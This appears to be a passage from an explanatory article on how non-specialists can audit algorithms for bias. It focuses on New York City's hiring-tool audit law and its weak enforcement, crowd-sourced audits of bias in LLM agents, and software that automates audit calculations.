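| Examining the model's internals | Advanced | Texts that represent the concept fairly | Confidentiality terms | Advanced | Advanced |

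One advantage of black-box access, according to Cen and Alur, is that an auditor can test a system from end to end without necessarily being technically proficient. Development records are harder to use, but some of the most important facts in them can be stated in a sentence. Around 2017, for example, one formula behind Facebook's news feed counted an emoji "reaction" to a post five times as much as a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. A journalist who had seen the formula in 2017 could have asked why reactions counted for more.

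People outside machine learning also have powers that a specialist may lack. A regulator can demand records, and a lawyer can ask a court to order their release. An employer can require access in its contract with the software's vendor, as the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advises.

### Where specialists need help

Some judgements in an audit tend to go wrong when machine-learning specialists make them alone. The hospital software described earlier predicted costs accurately, but recognising that cost was a poor measure of need took knowledge of health care. Amsterdam's team closed the gap between nationalities in its welfare model without checking how the model treated parents, a group a caseworker might have thought of. Early tests of hiring models found almost no gap between groups, but they used much simpler prompts than a recruiter would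 probably write.

These are individual cases, so they don't prove that a mixed team always does better. But the choice of target, groups and test cases can decide an audit's result, and none of those choices requires knowing how a neural network works.

### What New York City's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of whether routine audits can work with simple arithmetic and no access to the model's internals. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion, if the employer relies on the output heavily enough. The employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

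The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor of a tool that selects people to calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool scores people instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor does these calculations by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, and reports how many people were left out because their category is unknown.

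The rule's definition of an independent auditor requires impartial judgement but no qualification in statistics or machine learning. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either.

The auditor normally works from records of the tool's past use. An employer may rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributes its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide disparities in particular jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish pooled impact ratios from those for a single position. An employer may use test data, such as invented applicants, only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. According to Cen and Alur, the auditor can't infer missing race or sex, so anyone who didn't report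 one is left out of comparisons based on it.

### The rule on groups below 2%

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This rule is meant to avoid unreliable figures, but it depends on a group's share of the data rather than its size. In a set of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough to analyse.

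A tiny group in a small dataset must stay in the calculation. One of the city's worked examples has 168 applicants, four of whom (2.4%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four scored above the median, so their rate of 75% ties with that of Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth had also scored above the median, his group's rate would have been 100%, and the impact ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75. An auditor with some training in statistics would know not to read much into either figure.

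*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) argues that the city should abolish the 2% rule because it can exclude the people most vulnerable to bias. The exclusion is less complete than the paper suggests. The employer must still publish the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate, so anyone can calculate the missing ratio.

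Auditors can also find inconsistencies by checking the sums. Another of the city's examples lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. When the same example splits them by sex, there are 395 applicants and 172 selections. The 13 people missing from the second count can't account for the 32 missing selections. The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 using the first set of figures and 0.84 using the second.

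### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law because it gives the output no more weight than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

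The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer has a financial reason to do this. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published disparity could lead to a far more expensive discrimination case.

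Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to place it in the 53%.

Many of the audits had flaws that a careful reader could find without seeing the model:

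- 54% reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible when the comparison is with the most selected group. Auditors had generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.
- Some audits that relied on test data had invented the scores with a random number generator. These could reveal nothing about the tool.
- 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits more applicants had unknown demographics than known ones.

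Gerchick and colleagues used simple arithmetic to show how much missing demographic data could change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selected 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their group. If all 50 belong to group B and the tool rejected them all, group B's selection rate falls to 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio falls to 0.60. If the tool selected them all, group B's rate rises to 63%, above group A's 50%.

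In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the least favourable assumption about the missing applicants. The figure was 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. Both figures show that a published ratio of 0.9 may be weak evidence of fairness, but neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

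### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

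The 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Its publisher, DCI Consulting Group, itself conducts audits under Local Law 144. The city has declined to investigate all 17 fully, so it is unclear how many were actual violations.

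The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling New York City's 311 helpline about hiring tools. 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Candidates can't complain to the department about a bad result, because its web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites complaints only about a missing audit, summary or notice.

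The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It refused to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, citing limited resources.

The department got a new commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes tougher enforcement overall, but the department's first targets were hidden fees and misleading subscriptions. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, and doesn't change the audit requirement.

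The city's rule takes its race and sex categories from the form that large companies use to report workforce data to the federal EEOC. The EEOC has voted to stop collecting those reports, so the city may have to define the categories itself.

### Which failures came from a lack of expertise

Some of the failures came from a lack of expertise. Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga, who headed the department at the time, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The city's technology office was available to help, but the Comptroller found that the department hadn't consulted it when deciding on possible violations. The random test scores and impossible impact ratios also reflect a lack of expertise, but in basic statistics rather than machine learning.

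Other failures came from the law's scope. Even an expert auditor can't examine a tool that the employer has decided is exempt. The law doesn't require audits to cover age, disability or pregnancy. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The misrouted calls and the reliance on complaints are failures of enforcement. *Null Compliance* said the department relied on complaints because the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. But according to Timko and Schmidt's account of the later review, the department is allowed to look for violations without a complaint and rarely does. Applicants are unlikely to know that a tool needed an audit, so waiting for complaints will miss most violations, however skilled the staff are.

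The Washington Legal Foundation reports that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify people about these tools but not to audit them. Courts may still consider whether an employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. A simple comparison of outcomes could therefore support a legal claim in Illinois, whereas in New York City the same comparison can satisfy the audit law whatever the result. In June 2026, Illinois postponed its detailed rules on notifying employees.

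### Audits by users and crowds

Ordinary users have found bias that companies missed. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic picture previews seemed to favour white faces. They ran a simple paired test by posting pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. In 2021, Twitter held a bias bounty contest on the tool that cropped the previews. Researchers have since built systems that help users and communities run their own audits.

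Volunteers are useful for searches that would take a small team too long, but someone has to check what they find. The students who searched for New York's audit reports had an hour of training and were told to record anything that might be one. Of the documents they recorded, 31% were audit reports. The researchers removed the rest, and emails to employers turned up two reports that the students had missed.

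In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (November 2026) instead asked a crowd which biases deserve attention in AI agents, which are systems that carry out everyday tasks for a user. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, play invented people of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 people in each group. Each invented person chose between two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers found 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

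They then showed 306 of these scenarios, two at a time, to 500 US adults, who made 8,010 choices about which of the two should have priority for a bias review. A larger gap raised a scenario's priority when the groups differed in political views, but made almost no difference when they differed in race or gender identity. Participants gave higher priority to scenarios in which everyone in a group made the same choice, which many found implausible or stereotyped. They also saw problems in situations that an official audit would ignore. At a fishing tournament, for example, the model's Native American characters visited a tent without joining in, and one participant objected that this made them look less sociable than the Hispanic characters.

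But participants sometimes let a stereotype pass because they believed it. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant complained that this portrayed women as fearful, while another thought it was what a woman would do. When male characters called their children's caregivers more often than female ones did, a participant rejected the result, saying women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure".

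Participants also gave gender identity the lowest priority. One scenario, in which all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones, ranked 276th out of 306. Some participants found the behaviour believable, although 20 real people would hardly all act the same way.

Individual opinions were a poor guide, since different participants who saw the same pair of scenarios agreed only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The combined choices were more informative. In them, 70 scenarios stood out as clearly higher or lower priority, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. A crowd can therefore suggest what to investigate, but its vote shouldn't settle whether something is biased. The participants weren't a representative sample of the public or of the groups portrayed. Alexander and colleagues recommend including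 people from those groups and recording minority views.

### Software that runs the audit

Software can do much of an audit's calculation and programming. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, which sells a tool that automates the calculations New York requires, for what they describe as a fraction of the cost of a manual audit. They point out that auditors depend on the data they receive. The population figures in some published audits made them suspect that the applicants weren't from New York. The law doesn't say where the records must come from or how recent they must be, so software can calculate an impact ratio correctly from the wrong records. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators rerun a small share of audits in full, using the actual system, to deter dishonest reporting.

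Other tools help auditors choose what to examine. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used an "unsupervised" bias detection tool, which searches for unusual groups without being given a list of groups to compare. Such a tool may find a group that nobody had considered, but a person still has to work out who is in it and whether the difference is unfair. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that flags individual hiring decisions and needs only a single command for each stage of the analysis. The paper recommends sending flagged decisions to a person, because automatically acting on a false alarm could harm the candidates the tool is meant to protect.

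Language models make auditing easier still for people without machine-learning training, since they can write both the test cases and the program that submits them. In the crowd study, GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios that Alexander and colleagues then used to test it. Two researchers tried to guess which characteristic each scenario was meant to test, because if both could guess it, the wording might have been prompting the stereotype. One rejected scenario about race offered a choice between "exploring international foods" and "browsing local products". The researchers discussed 40 scenarios that might have given the characteristic away and excluded 26.

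Automation also makes it easy to keep trying until something looks significant. If a scenario showed no significant difference, the software could replace it up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The researchers tested 804 combinations of activity and characteristic, so this could produce about 150 false alarms even if the model had no biases. Chance can't explain most of the 506 differences they found, but it might explain any particular one. Two other models showed the same ordering of groups in more than 90% of the 306 scenarios, which is reassuring. The study can't show how common such biases are, because the software was searching for them.

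An auditor who can't read code can still test auditing software on cases with known answers. Software that analyses outcomes should calculate an impact ratio of 0.75 from the bank's table of 600 and 450 approvals. Software that runs paired tests should find no difference between identical applications beyond the system's ordinary variation, and should detect a bias that someone has added deliberately. The automated search for unstated influences described earlier detected 34 of 40 biases added this way. An auditor should also read a sample of the cases with someone who knows the field. None of these checks would reveal that the software had left out an important group, so people still need to review the list of groups.

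### What a closed model prevents an auditor from concluding

Without a view inside the model, an auditor usually can't say why a gap exists, and the provider's explanation may leave out the actual reason. A non-specialist also can't certify that a model is unbiased, since the next group or type of application might produce a gap. (A specialist with full access would struggle to certify this too.)

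An auditor can establish a good deal from outcomes alone. This evidence is sometimes enough to make the company justify its system, as in the Dutch case against Meta. Recorded decisions and paired tests are especially informative when used together.

Suppose the bank's approval rates differ by 15 percentage points, but a test with 1,000 pairs of realistic applications finds that changing the name has almost no effect. An auditor without machine-learning training can report that the gap is real and that the bank's response to names probably isn't the main cause. The auditor can then ask the bank which inputs produce the gap, and whether it could predict repayment as well without them.
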